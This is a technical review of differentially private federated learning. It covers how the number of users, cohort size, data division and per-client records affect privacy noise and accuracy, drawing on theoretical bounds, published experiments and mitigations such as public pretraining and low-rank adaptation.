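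One way to repair this step is to use the penalty for moving away from the current model. If the penalty is (γ/2) times the squared distance and no record's gradient exceeds β, one record can move the client's exact minimiser by at most 2β/(nγ). The noise then has a different constant but depends on n and N as before. This argument needs convex losses and clients that solve their local problem exactly, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

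The assumption that the server is honest has more effect on how the error depends on the number of users. Protecting clients from a server that reads every upload requires u = T. The average then carries noise of 2cTS/(n√N · ε), which is √N times as much as before, and the squared error falls as 1/N instead of 1/N².

### The claim of a best cohort size

In Theorem 3, the server draws m of the N clients at random for each round. Wei and colleagues conclude that convergence is best at some m smaller than N. A smaller m raises the sampling error, but in their formula it also lowers the privacy noise. Their conclusion contradicts Räisä and colleagues' result that sampling reduces computation but doesn't improve accuracy.

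The disagreement comes from the privacy calculation. If each round may spend ε/T, random sampling allows the participants a larger value ε′, and the noise on the average is proportional to 1/(mε′). Wei and colleagues use

ε′ = −ln(1 − (N/m) · (1 − e^(−ε/T))).

Differential privacy requires the ratio of the two probabilities to stay between e^(−ε/T) and e^(ε/T), and their proof checks only the lower limit. Under random sampling the upper limit is stricter, and it gives

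ε′ = ln(1 + (N/m) · (e^(ε/T) − 1)),

the inverse of the sampling rule in the previous section. For N = 1,000, T = 25 and ε = 8, the paper's formula makes the noise on the average 19% lower with a cohort of 500 than with all 1,000 clients. The stricter formula makes it 14% higher. The theorem also multiplies its noise terms by factors that grow with m/N, but the one-step inequality has no such factors.

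The paper's formula is undefined for some of its own simulations. With 20 of 50 clients, 25 rounds and ε = 50, it takes the logarithm of a negative number. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that leaving clients out improves convergence. After the corrections, a larger population is still beneficial, and there is still a best number of rounds when λ is negative.

### How many users an accurate average needs

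Minimax results describe the error of the best possible method on the hardest data. The basic problem is to estimate the average of N vectors, one per user, each with d entries and a length of at most 1. Each round of training requires solving this problem for the clients' updates.

Under central differential privacy, the Gaussian mechanism reaches a mean squared error of order

d · log(1/δ) / (N²ε²),

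as *Privacy Amplification via Compression* (2023) states. The matching lower bound comes from Steinke and Ullman. In the form that *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) uses, an accuracy of ϱ requires at least about √(d · log(1/δ))/(εϱ) records, provided that δ is somewhat smaller than one divided by their number. Solving for ϱ² gives the same rate.

Local differential privacy is much more demanding. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) proved for ε up to 1 that N users are worth only about Nε²/d users without privacy. Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, extended the lower bound to every ε, and to clients and a server that exchange any number of messages. For vectors of length at most 1, their bound on the privacy error is of order

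d / (N · min(ε, ε²)),

and known methods reach it. Above ε = 1, the error falls only in proportion to 1/ε, so weaker privacy brings less relief.

Suppose a model has a million parameters and the squared error should be 0.01, which means a typical error one tenth as long as the longest possible update. Without constants and the logarithm, the two rates give these numbers of users:

| ε | Users needed, central | Users needed, local |
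|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 8 | Outside the range of the classical noise formula | 12.5 million |

For ε up to 1, the number of users needed under local differential privacy is again the square of the number needed under central differential privacy. At δ = 10⁻⁷, the logarithmic factor raises the central numbers about fourfold. Smaller models need far fewer users. With 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, a model needs about 320 users under central privacy and about 100,000 under local privacy.

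*Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) gives a general reason for the gap. If a trusted party shuffles the users' noisy reports so that nobody knows who sent which, the shuffled reports satisfy central differential privacy with an ε smaller by a factor of about √N. If a local method were too accurate, shuffling its reports would therefore produce a central method with error below the central lower bound, which is impossible. This argument applies only to local methods covered by the shuffling theorem.

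These lower bounds describe the worst case. Duchi and Rogers' proof relies on independent entries, and they point out that correlated entries can allow faster convergence. A real model whose updates lie mostly in a few directions may therefore need fewer users than the table suggests. Duchi and Rogers also prove a lower bound for logistic regression, so the limit isn't confined to averages. With enough users, the excess loss of locally private logistic regression is at least of order d²/(N · min(ε, ε²)) on the hardest data.

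### The same data in fewer or more hands

Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, study record-level privacy for N hospitals with n records each, where patients trust their own hospital but not the server or the other hospitals. For convex losses and data from the same distribution everywhere, they prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithms. The excess loss is of order

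1/√(nN) + √d / (εn√N).

The left-hand term is the ordinary error from limited data. With a trusted shuffler, the privacy term falls to √d/(εnN), which matches the central lower bound. This reduction is large when many clients each hold little data. The table shows three ways to divide 200,000 records among clients, for a million parameters and ε = 1, again without constants and logarithms.

| Division of the records | Error without privacy | Added error, no trusted party | Added error, trusted shuffler |
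|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clients with 10,000 each | 0.0022 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| 2,000 clients with 100 each | 0.0022 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| 200,000 clients with 1 each | 0.0022 | 2.2 | 0.005 |

More clients help only if they bring more data. Dividing the same records among more clients doesn't change the error with a trusted party, but it raises the error without one, because each client has to hide one record among fewer others. Privacy adds little error if the number of parameters d is below about nε², where n is the number of records per client, however many clients there are. A hospital with 10,000 records could therefore help train a model with up to about 10,000 parameters at ε = 1, and privacy would add almost no error.

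Lowy and Razaviyayn's upper bound was weaker for hospitals with different kinds of patients, because it raised the privacy term to the power 4/5, which turns 0.022 into 0.048. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) gives algorithms that reach the optimal error on this kind of data too.

Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, obtain a similar rule for the squared error of the parameters themselves. They measure privacy by a number μ, which equals √(2ρ) for Gaussian noise, and protect each record from an honest-but-curious server. Up to logarithms, their lower bound for μ below 1 is

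d / Σᵢ min(nᵢ, nᵢ²μ²/d),

where the sum runs over the clients and nᵢ is the number of records client i holds. A client with nᵢ records thus counts as if it had min(nᵢ, nᵢ²μ²/d) records without privacy. With d = 100 and μ = 0.5, a client with 100 records counts as 25, while one with 400 or more counts in full. The lower bound assumes that clients use fresh records in every round and that all data come from one distribution.

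The upper bound depends on the algorithm. If clients send a noisy gradient in every round, the error matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The noise per round grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while in Wei and colleagues' method it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Federated averaging with only a few rounds has an additional error of order d²/n², which doesn't depend on the number of clients. This error arises because each client's best model is slightly biased when it has few records, and averaging more clients doesn't remove a bias they share. For a model of fixed size, federated averaging therefore stays near the optimum only while the number of clients is below roughly the square root of the total number of records, or about 140 clients for 20,000 records. Auddy and colleagues raise this limit to roughly the total number of records to the power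 2/3, or about 740 clients, by adding one round in which clients correct their models using the curvature of the loss.

Clients also get much stronger protection against outsiders than against the server. Auddy and colleagues show that if each client's uploads satisfy a privacy guarantee of μ, the guarantee against someone who sees only the averaged models is μ/√N, where N is the number of clients. With 10,000 equal clients, μ/√N is 100 times smaller than μ.

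*Optimal Federated Learning for Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Distributed Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cai, Chakraborty and Vuursteen, 2024) finds the same effect when estimating an unknown curve from one message per client. Its upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors for ε up to a fixed constant. For curves with about one derivative, 10,000 records in total and ε = 1, privacy adds almost no error if each client has at least 22 records. If each client has only one record, privacy raises the squared error from about 0.002 to 0.01.

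### When the guarantee protects the whole client

Extra records per user make up for having fewer users less well under user-level privacy than under record-level privacy. *Rate Optimality and Phase Transition for User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (2024) compares rates for N users with n records each. With central noise, the privacy part of the squared error falls as 1/(N²n²) if the guarantee protects single records, but only as 1/(N²n) if it protects whole users. With 100 records per user, user-level protection makes this error 100 times as large. With local noise, N users with n records each do as well as Nn users with one record each, as long as n isn't too large. In both settings, if the number of users is fixed, some error remains no matter how much data each user has.

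*Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (2026) proves a stricter limit for data in which extreme values are common. When ε is at most 1 and there are very few users, no method can guarantee a finite error on all such data. Above a minimum number of users, the paper's upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

Differences between clients add to the number of users required. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) mainly studies clients that send false updates, but its lower bound also covers the case in which all are honest. Any method with user-level privacy then has an error of at least order

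d · G² · log(1/δ) / (ε²N²),

where G measures how much the clients' gradients differ. If G doubles, it takes twice as many clients to keep this bound at the same level. The number of records per client doesn't appear, because the data may be arbitrary and all of one client's records may point in the same unusual direction.

### Differing clients and the size of the cohort

When clients differ, a small cohort may represent the population poorly even without noise. *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026) tested cohorts of 1, 4, 8 and 16 from a group of 16 differing clients, and smaller cohorts ended further from the lowest loss. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Convex Optimization* (2025) also finds that partial participation adds a variance term when clients differ.

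*Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) separates this error from the noise. Its upper bound applies to models whose parameters have to lie on a smooth curved surface. It multiplies the error from differences between clients by

(1/m) · (N − m)/(N − 1)

and the variance of the privacy noise by 1/m. With 20 clients, raising the cohort from 5 to 10 lowers the first factor from 0.16 to 0.05, and with all 20 it is zero. The noise factor falls only from 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.05. Besides its bias, which no cohort size removes, clipping can make clients' updates differ more from one another, and this adds to the error that a small cohort causes.

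The noise factor assumes that each client adds the same noise regardless of how often it takes part. If every client has a fixed total budget, the benefit can disappear. Xu and colleagues prove convergence bounds for federated averaging in which each client has its own budget. Doubling the cohort doubles how often a client joins, and therefore the noise variance it needs each time. The average then covers twice as many clients, and the two effects cancel. Their privacy error is

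Σₖ pₖ² · d · Vₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of selecting client k at each draw. Vₖ is larger for clients with stricter budgets or less data, and the cohort size m doesn't appear. With equal clients, the sum is dV/N, so it falls as the population grows.

In that case, a larger cohort helps only by better representing clients' differing data. Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't measure this benefit because it uses a hypothetical average over all clients, weighted by their selection probabilities, and leaves out the error from sampling only a few of them.

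Unequal budgets can make a large population behave like a much smaller one. Suppose 100 clients are equally likely to be selected, but ten have strict budgets that require ten times the usual noise, so their Vₖ is 100 instead of 1. The sum of pₖ²Vₖ rises from 0.01 to 0.109, about the same as for nine clients with ordinary budgets. This is why Xu and colleagues propose selecting clients partly by budget.

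For strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below a positive minimum, part of Xu and colleagues' bound shrinks with more rounds, but the rest remains. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the noise part keeps growing with more rounds, so the bound eventually rises. Xu and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but both theorems are upper bounds, so they don't rule out a better method that leaves less error. The minimax lower bounds prove that privacy leaves some error for any fixed number of users on the hardest data, though that error may be much smaller than the one in Xu and colleagues' bound.

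## What happens in experiments when the number of users is varied?

In experiments with privacy noise, adding users usually makes the trained model more accurate. Noise that ruins training with a hundred users per round may have almost no effect with several thousand. But most experiments also give larger groups more data, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from weaker noise in the averaged update. The few experiments that separate the two effects suggest that weaker noise accounts for most of the gain. Without noise, accuracy improves little beyond about 50 users per round, and dividing a fixed amount of data among more users slows training.

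### Handwritten digits with 100 to 10,000 clients

Geyer and colleagues ran one of the first such tests in 2017 on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit and gave each client 600 of them, so most clients held only two of the ten digits. The server added central noise to protect whole clients, and training stopped once it used up a privacy budget of ε = 8. For each number of clients, Geyer and colleagues searched over cohort sizes, noise levels and local training settings and kept the most accurate model.

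| Clients | δ | Accuracy | Rounds | Updates sent in total | Average cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, without noise | – | 97% | 380 | 38,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 10⁻³ | 78% | 11 | 550 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 92% | 54 | 11,880 | 220 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 96% | 412 | 209,500 | 508 |

The last column divides the number of updates by the number of rounds. With 100 clients, the privacy budget ran out after 11 rounds, long before the model had finished learning. With 10,000 clients, it lasted for 412 rounds, even though the average client joined 21 rounds instead of 5.5. For the same z and S, the noise on the averaged update is ten times smaller with a cohort of 508 than with one of 50. The paper's mistaken variance formula would make it only about three times smaller.

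Even 78% accuracy is far better than a client could achieve alone, because a model trained on only two digits can classify at most about a fifth of the test images correctly. Geyer and colleagues therefore suggest that several hundred hospitals could benefit from training together under this kind of privacy.

The 100 clients together already hold all of MNIST, so Geyer and colleagues repeated images to supply the larger groups. Each image appears about 10 times with 1,000 clients and 100 times with 10,000. The higher accuracy therefore can't come from more varied images, which makes this experiment more informative about noise than most. But the repetition makes the privacy guarantee less realistic, because hiding one client does little to hide an image that a hundred clients hold.

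δ also differs between the groups. The smallest group had a δ 1,000 times as large as the largest group's, so it needed less noise to reach ε = 8 and still did worst. An equal δ would probably have widened the gap in accuracy. The server also set the clipping norm in each round to the median length of the clients' updates, without adding noise to that median. So, strictly speaking, none of the three models satisfies the stated guarantee, although Geyer and colleagues expect the leak to be small. They ran the noise-free comparison only with 100 clients, so the one-point gap between 96% and 97% doesn't measure exactly how much accuracy is lost to privacy with 10,000.

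### Language models with the same noise but different cohorts

In their 2017 paper, McMahan and colleagues trained a model with 1.35 million parameters to predict the next word in Reddit posts. They kept 763,430 users and cut each user's text to 1,600 words, so every user had the same weight. They measured accuracy by how often the model's top guess was the correct next word.

With 100 users per round and each update clipped to a length of at most S = 20, a noise multiplier of z = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each parameter of the average. The resulting noise vector has a length of about 230. McMahan and colleagues report that this much noise "destroys accuracy". The model tolerated only much weaker noise, and accuracy fell slightly late in training once the standard deviation exceeded 0.012.

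They then calculated how many users per round would bring the noise down to a tolerable level while keeping z = 1. The table gives the results after 5,000 rounds, with δ = 10⁻⁹.

| Noise per parameter of the average | Clipping norm S | Cohort needed for z = 1 | ε with 763,430 users | ε with 100 million users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | No guarantee | No guarantee | 17.62% |
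| 0.003 | 15 | 5,000 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 17.49% |
| 0.006 | 10 | 1,667 | 2.3 | 0.99 | 17.04% |
| 0.012 | 15 | 1,250 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 16.33% |

With 763,430 users, the larger cohorts also have a larger ε, so part of their advantage comes from weaker privacy. With 100 million users, the values of ε are nearly equal, and a model trained with cohorts of 5,000 is still 1.2 percentage points more accurate than one trained with cohorts of 1,250. The loss of accuracy compared with noise-free training is small, at 0.13 points. In a separate test, training on text from a different source lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

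The accuracies in the table are estimates from models that McMahan and colleagues trained with only 100 users per round, using the noise that the larger cohort would have had. To check this method, they trained one model with 100 users per round and another with 1,250, both with S = 15 and a noise level of 0.012. The two accuracy curves were almost identical, but only the larger cohort had a meaningful privacy guarantee, with ε = 1.97 after 3,000 rounds.

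This is strong evidence that the extra users helped mainly by reducing the noise. The larger cohort contributed 12.5 times as much text per round, yet had no visible advantage when the noise was the same. However, McMahan and colleagues checked this at only one noise level, and the figure for 5,000 users depends on the same being true in that case.

Private training with the larger cohort took about 60 times as much total computation to reach 17.5% accuracy. Noise-free training took 4,120 rounds with 100 users per round, while private training took 4,980 rounds with 5,000 users per round. McMahan and colleagues also checked whether noise biased the model towards very common words, and found little effect until the noise was strong enough to reduce accuracy.

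The paper repeats the experiment with a method in which each client sends a single gradient instead of training for several steps. At z = 1, its settings imply a cohort of about 1,000 for this method and 1,500 for federated averaging, although the paper reverses the two numbers. Training with single gradients takes many more rounds, which raises the privacy loss. With 5,000 users per round, ε grows from 3.8 after 3,000 rounds to 8.9 after 20,000.

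### Ranking search results with and without noise

*Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, 2024) tests models that learn from users' clicks how to order search results. It compares groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 clients, each with and without noise. This shows whether a small group fails because of the noise or because it has little data. The clients were simulated users who ran queries from a public dataset and clicked on results with varying reliability. In each round, every client ran two searches and updated its copy of the model.

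Each client clipped its whole parameter vector to a length of 2.5 and added a small random share of noise. The shares combined to give the sum a noise level of about 1.6 per parameter, regardless of the number of clients. Averaging divides this by the number of clients, so the noise level in the average is about 0.16 with 10 clients, 0.016 with 100 and 0.0016 with 1,000.

With noise, the group of 10 users did poorly, while the groups of 100 and 1,000 lost little or nothing. Wang explains that noise has a large effect when a round draws on only 20 searches. But the noise-free group of 10 also had only 20 searches per round, and it did almost as well as the larger noise-free groups, with no statistically significant differences between them. So a shortage of data alone can't explain why the group of 10 did poorly with noise.

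The privacy guarantee in this experiment is much weaker than its stated ε = 4.5 suggests. The algorithm sets the noise to give ε = 4.5 in each round and doesn't increase it for longer training. Over the 200 rounds of Wang's main experiments on this dataset, the per-round values add up to ε = 900. A guarantee of 4.5 for the whole run would need far more noise, and 100 clients might then be too few.

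Wang also tested an older method with local differential privacy, in which each client sends a score for its search results instead of model parameters. The client reports the true score with 90% probability and otherwise reports a different score at random. Wang fixed the total number of model updates at two million and compared 50, 1,000 and 2,000 clients. On two small datasets, 50 clients were too few for a simple linear model. On the larger dataset, 50 clients usually did better than 1,000 or 2,000. Wang did not repeat this comparison without the random scores, so it is unclear whether they caused the differences.

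### Larger cohorts without noise

A larger cohort represents the population better, so it should help to some extent even without noise. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, measured this benefit on four tasks: classifying photographs, recognising handwritten characters, and predicting text from Shakespeare's plays and from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The populations ranged from 500 to 342,477 clients. Each experiment ran for 1,500 rounds, with five repetitions.

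Raising the cohort from 1 to 10 clients often made training much faster. Somewhere between 10 and 50 clients, adding more stopped helping much. The range was similar for the photographs and for Stack Overflow, although 50 clients are 10% of the first population and only 0.015% of the second. Larger cohorts still needed somewhat fewer rounds, and sometimes reached accuracies that small ones did not reach in 1,500 rounds, but they processed far more examples to reach the same accuracy.

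Larger cohorts can also make training less stable if clients' data differ. The current model may fit one client's data so badly that the client sends an extremely large update, and a large cohort is more likely to include such a client. In the handwriting task, Charles and colleagues tuned the step size for 10 clients and then enlarged the cohort. They counted a run as failed if its training accuracy fell by at least half in a single round. No run failed with 10 clients, but 80% failed with 800. Clipping the updates, which differentially private training already does, prevented all of these failures.

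On the photographs, cohorts of 50 to 400 clients reached about the same training accuracy with one of the optimisers, but the larger cohorts did worse on new images. Charles and colleagues did not see this in the handwriting and Stack Overflow tasks, which have many more clients. They suggest that the problem arises when the cohort is large relative to the population, and leave open whether privacy noise could reduce it.

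The returns diminish partly because different clients' updates are almost at right angles to one another after several local training steps, so much of each update cancels out in the average. On Stack Overflow, the length of the average with m clients fell in proportion to 1/√m, so 800 clients produced an average about a quarter as long as that of 50 clients.

This cancellation also helps explain why private training benefits from thousands of clients when noise-free training levels off at about 50. The noise has to be small compared with what the updates have in common, which may be much less than their individual length. Suppose every update has length 1 and the average cosine between two updates is 0.01. The average of m updates then has a typical length of

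√(1/m + 0.01 · (1 − 1/m)).

The average update has length 0.17 for 50 clients and approaches 0.1 for very large cohorts. With a million parameters and z = 1, the central noise falls to length 0.1 only when the cohort reaches 10,000. If all updates pointed in the same direction, their average would have length 1, and a cohort of 1,000 would be enough to reduce the noise to that length.

Charles and colleagues also tried starting with 50 clients per round and doubling the cohort every 300 rounds, up to 800. This used data almost as efficiently as a constant cohort of 50 and reached a final accuracy closer to that of a large cohort. Geyer and colleagues likewise got better private models when the cohort grew during training.

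A more recent experiment without noise also found no steady benefit from adding clients. *Benchmarking Federated Learning for Throughput Prediction in 5G Live Streaming Applications* (2025) trained models to predict connection speeds with 4 to 20 clients, and about 8 gave the best balance of accuracy and stability. The clients came from four datasets with different networks and locations. The predictions explained 94.32% of the variation with five clients from one dataset and 94.31% with all 20 clients from the four datasets.

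### Dividing the same data among more clients

When a fixed dataset is divided among more clients, each client has less data to train on. Banse, Kreischer and Oliva i Jürgens (2024), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*, divided 60,000 images of digits among 1, 5 or 10 clients. Without noise, training was slower with more clients. Banse and colleagues explain that each client optimises the model for its own data, so the clients' models can drift towards different solutions.

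Differences between the clients' data can't fully explain the slowdown, because it also appeared when the images were distributed at random. A simpler cause is the experiment's design, in which each client goes through its data once per round in batches of 128 images. A single client with all 60,000 images takes 469 training steps per round, while each of 10 clients sharing them takes only 47. Averaging the 10 resulting models makes the result less erratic but doesn't add their steps together.

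Differences between clients seem to slow training further. When Banse and colleagues grouped the digits by writer, so that each client's images had their own style, adding clients delayed training more than it had when the images were distributed randomly. After 100 rounds, however, all the models reached about 98% accuracy.

Banse and colleagues tested noise only with 10 clients, so their results with noise don't show the effect of adding clients. On the randomly distributed images, noise reduced accuracy from over 95% to about 75%, even at ε = 100. On the images grouped by writer, training with noise failed to produce a usable model. It also failed to improve accuracy on a medical dataset with only 96 training records, about 10 per client.

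Auddy and colleagues compared adding new data with redistributing the same data in simulations published in 2026. They trained logistic regression models with record-level privacy, with each client adding noise, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. Error fell for all four methods they tested when they raised the number of clients from 20 to 60 and each new client brought its own records.

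When a fixed total of 20,000 records was split among more clients, the error of federated averaging rose sharply. The error of the other three methods, which send gradients in every round or correct the clients' models afterwards, stayed fairly stable. The rise matches the bias that Auddy and colleagues derive for federated averaging, which quadruples when the same records are split among twice as many clients. How much splitting the data increases the error depends on the training method, and noise isn't the only cause of the increase.

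Under record-level privacy, splitting the same data among more clients can also weaken the privacy guarantee. In *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026), a bank dataset of about 10,000 records gave ε = 0.36 after 10 rounds with three clients (roughly 3,300 records each) and 0.68 with ten (roughly 1,000 each). A smaller dataset of about 1,000 records gave ε = 2.42 with ten clients (roughly 100 each).

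### Separating the effect of users from the effect of data

Most experiments that add users change both the amount of training data and the noise in the average. In simulations from 2019, Wei and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST with 50, 60, 80 and 100 clients, at ε = 60 and δ = 0.01. The loss was lower with more clients, as their theorem predicts. They attribute this to the additional training data and to averaging over more clients, which reduces the noise. By their formula, going from 50 to 100 clients halves the noise if an outsider intercepts at most one upload per client. The simulations don't show how much of the improvement comes from each change.

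Wei and colleagues also kept the population at 50 and varied how many clients joined each round. An intermediate cohort size gave the lowest loss at every privacy level they tested. But their formula for sampled cohorts gives too little noise, so this optimum may result from that error. The simulations also used ε values of 50 and above, so they provide little evidence about strong privacy.

A newer comparison has similar problems. *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (2025) compared 10 and 20 clients per round on identically distributed data, with a fixed privacy budget of 200. Training with 20 clients gave higher accuracy throughout. With 10 clients, the best accuracy in the first 40 rounds was 57%, while training without noise eventually reached 90%. But 20 clients also supplied more data per round, and the method's adjustment for cohort size gave them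 a larger usable privacy budget.

The experiments with noise differ in what they changed along with the number of clients:

| Experiment | Number of clients | Change in data | Stated privacy | Noise-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geyer and colleagues | 100 to 10,000 in total | More copies of the same images | ε = 8, with different δ | Only with 100 clients |
| McMahan and colleagues, check of the shortcut | 100 or 1,250 per round | More text per round | Same noise on the average, different ε | Not part of this check |
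| Wang, main comparison | 10 to 1,000 in total | More searches per round | ε = 4.5 in each round | With every number of clients |
| Wei and colleagues | 50 to 100 in total | More training data | ε = 60 | Not with every number of clients |

A controlled experiment would vary the number of clients and the number of records per client separately. With MNIST, for example, researchers could give 6 images each to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 clients. They could then divide the full 60,000 images among the same numbers of clients, so that each client has 600, 60 or 6 images. Comparing the two series would separate the benefit of more clients from the benefit of more data.

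Researchers would need to train every combination of client count and amount of data with and without noise. The difference in accuracy between the two runs would be the accuracy lost to privacy for that combination. The protected unit, δ and the total ε would have to stay the same throughout. Each combination would also need its own step size, clipping norm and number of rounds, because settings tuned for one combination can fail for another. The collapses that Charles and colleagues observed happened with a step size tuned for 10 clients.

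Fixing ε per round instead of in total would favour large cohorts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Stochastic Primal-dual Learning with Differential Privacy*, prove that with a fixed ε per round, the total privacy loss of their method grows with the square root of the probability that a client joins. Raising that probability from 10% to 40% therefore doubles the total loss. Their convergence bound improves as more clients join, but privacy weakens unless each round also adds more noise.

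Training a large model for every combination of batch size, number of people and privacy budget would take a lot of compute. McKenna and colleagues instead keep the actual batch size fixed, vary the noise on the average gradient, and then calculate which combinations would produce each noise level. One set of training runs can therefore be used to estimate results for many different populations. Like McMahan and colleagues' shortcut, this works only if privacy noise matters much more than sampling error, which is a less safe assumption for a small cohort of clients with very different data.

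Such comparisons are more limited when training on real phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) tested only one combination of cohort size and number of rounds for each of its Gboard keyboard models, and calls for further experiments. It recommends setting the total work, T · m, just below the point at which a phone might have to join one more round, since that extra participation requires more noise. For the same total work, a larger cohort improves the ratio of m to z but leaves fewer rounds for training, and each round improves the model by less than the increase in cohort size would suggest.

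## How can training with few users be made to tolerate the noise?

A project that can't recruit more users can still limit the damage from privacy noise. It can start from a model trained on public data, train fewer parameters, ask clients for fewer updates, rely more on clients with looser privacy requirements, or share only part of the model. It can also correlate the noise across rounds, as some phone systems do, or protect single records instead of whole clients. Most experiments with cohorts of fewer than 100 protect only single records. The measured gains under user-level privacy come from groups of 148 to 2,000 users.

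### Starting from a publicly trained model

A model that starts close to a good solution needs fewer rounds of training on private data, so less noise is needed in each round for the same total privacy loss. If all clients join every round, a total privacy loss of ρ = 1 requires z ≈ 35 for 2,500 rounds but only z ≈ 3.5 for 25. With 20 clients, S = 1 and a million parameters, this reduces the length of the noise vector from about 1,770 to 177. That is still far longer than any average update, so a group this small also needs other methods.

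*Pub2FedIE* (2026) shows how much public data can shorten training, although its experiments did not add privacy noise. Several institutions trained language models to find medical terms in clinical text. After 30 training steps per client, models first trained on public biomedical data scored 13 to 14 points higher on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false findings. Combining the clients' models added about 4 points at that stage, but almost nothing after 120 steps.

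How much pretraining on public data helps under privacy noise depends on which public data is used. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) train a small model on each public source and use part of the private data to learn a weight for each source. This step needs little noise because it learns only one number per source. They then pretrain the main model on the weighted mixture and fine-tune it, with noise, on the rest of the private data.

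They tested this on emails from 148 Enron employees, with user-level privacy at ε = 1 and 16 public text sources. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 19.88 with equal weights to 16.78 with learned weights. Relaxing privacy to ε = 5 while keeping equal weights lowered it only to 18.24. In a test on chest X-rays with record-level privacy, learned weights roughly doubled the benefit of pretraining over starting from scratch. One party held all the private data in both tests, so they don't show how much pretraining would help a small federated group.

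Pretraining seems to help most when private data is scarce. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) tested private classifiers on tables of records. Pretraining helped on datasets with fewer than about 10,000 records, even when a language model had generated the "public" data. It did not help on a larger census dataset.

Data that anyone can obtain may still be sensitive. Chen and colleagues cite the X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR as an example of sensitive medical records, but use it as public pretraining data. Singhal, Ponkshe and colleagues (2025), in *Fed-SB*, argue that any privacy loss from pretraining has already happened once the pretrained model is released. That may be true for a project that downloads such a model, but the project's ε doesn't cover the people in the pretraining data. Choosing public data by its fit to private data can also leak information about the private data.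 When Chen and colleagues removed the noise from that step, they measured a privacy loss of up to ε = 5.6 in an audit.

### Training fewer parameters

The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With 20 clients, 10 million parameters, S = 1 and z = 1, the noise vector added to the average has length √10,000,000/20 ≈ 158. If the clients freeze most of the model and train only 10,000 parameters, the length falls to √10,000/20 = 5. Achieving the same reduction by adding clients would take about 630 in total.

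In the one-step calculation, for a gradient of length 1, noise multiplies the number of rounds by about 25,000 in the full model and by 26 in the small one. The small model's figure assumes that its 10,000 parameters capture most of the useful change. If the clients trained in 10,000 randomly chosen directions instead, the gradient would shrink by about the same factor as the noise, 32, and the noise would be as large relative to the gradient as in the full model.

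The usual way to choose the trainable parameters is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It keeps each large weight matrix W of a pretrained model fixed and adds the product BA of two narrow matrices. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, B could be 1,024 by 8 and A 8 by 1,024. Clients then train 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576, which makes the Euclidean norm of the noise vector about eight times smaller.

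However, multiplying two noisy matrices creates extra noise:

(B + noise_B)(A + noise_A) = BA + B · noise_A + noise_B · A + noise_B · noise_A.

The last term grows with the square of the noise level. If each entry of B and A carries noise of standard deviation s, this term alone is larger than the same noise applied directly to W once s exceeds 1/√8 ≈ 0.35. In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a matrix of that size and found that LoRA disturbed the weights less than full training when the noise was weak, and more when it was strong.

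Averaging causes another error. If one client has B = 3 and A = 1 and another has B = 1 and A = 3, both products are 3. But a server that averages the Bs and As separately gets 2 · 2 = 4. Singhal and colleagues avoid both problems by freezing A and B and training only a small square matrix R between them. They compared this with other methods on a task in which a language model decides whether one sentence follows from another, using three clients and record-level privacy at ε = 1.

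| What each client trains | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, averaged separately | 1,182,000 | 49.57% |
| A and B, with the averaging error corrected | 1,182,000 | 67.38% |
| B only | 592,000 | 70.11% |
| R with 32 rows and columns | 27,000 | 70.33% |
| R with 48 rows and columns | 58,000 | 73.70% |
| R with 64 rows and columns | 101,000 | 73.83% |

The number of parameters explains only a small part of these differences. Correcting the averaging error added 18 points without changing how many parameters were trained. Going from 592,000 parameters to 27,000 should make the noise vector almost five times shorter, yet accuracy hardly changed. Within Singhal and colleagues' method, training more parameters gave better results despite the longer noise vector, so the smallest set was too restrictive.

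Singhal and colleagues also state that ε falls when clients train fewer parameters, but this is true only if the norm of the whole noise vector stays fixed. At a fixed noise multiplier, ε doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and training fewer of them reduces the norm of the noise instead.

Freezing one matrix removes the squared noise term but limits what the model can learn. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) also describes this trade-off. Its method improved on earlier ones by up to 11.5% on a test of general knowledge and 46% on mathematical word problems.

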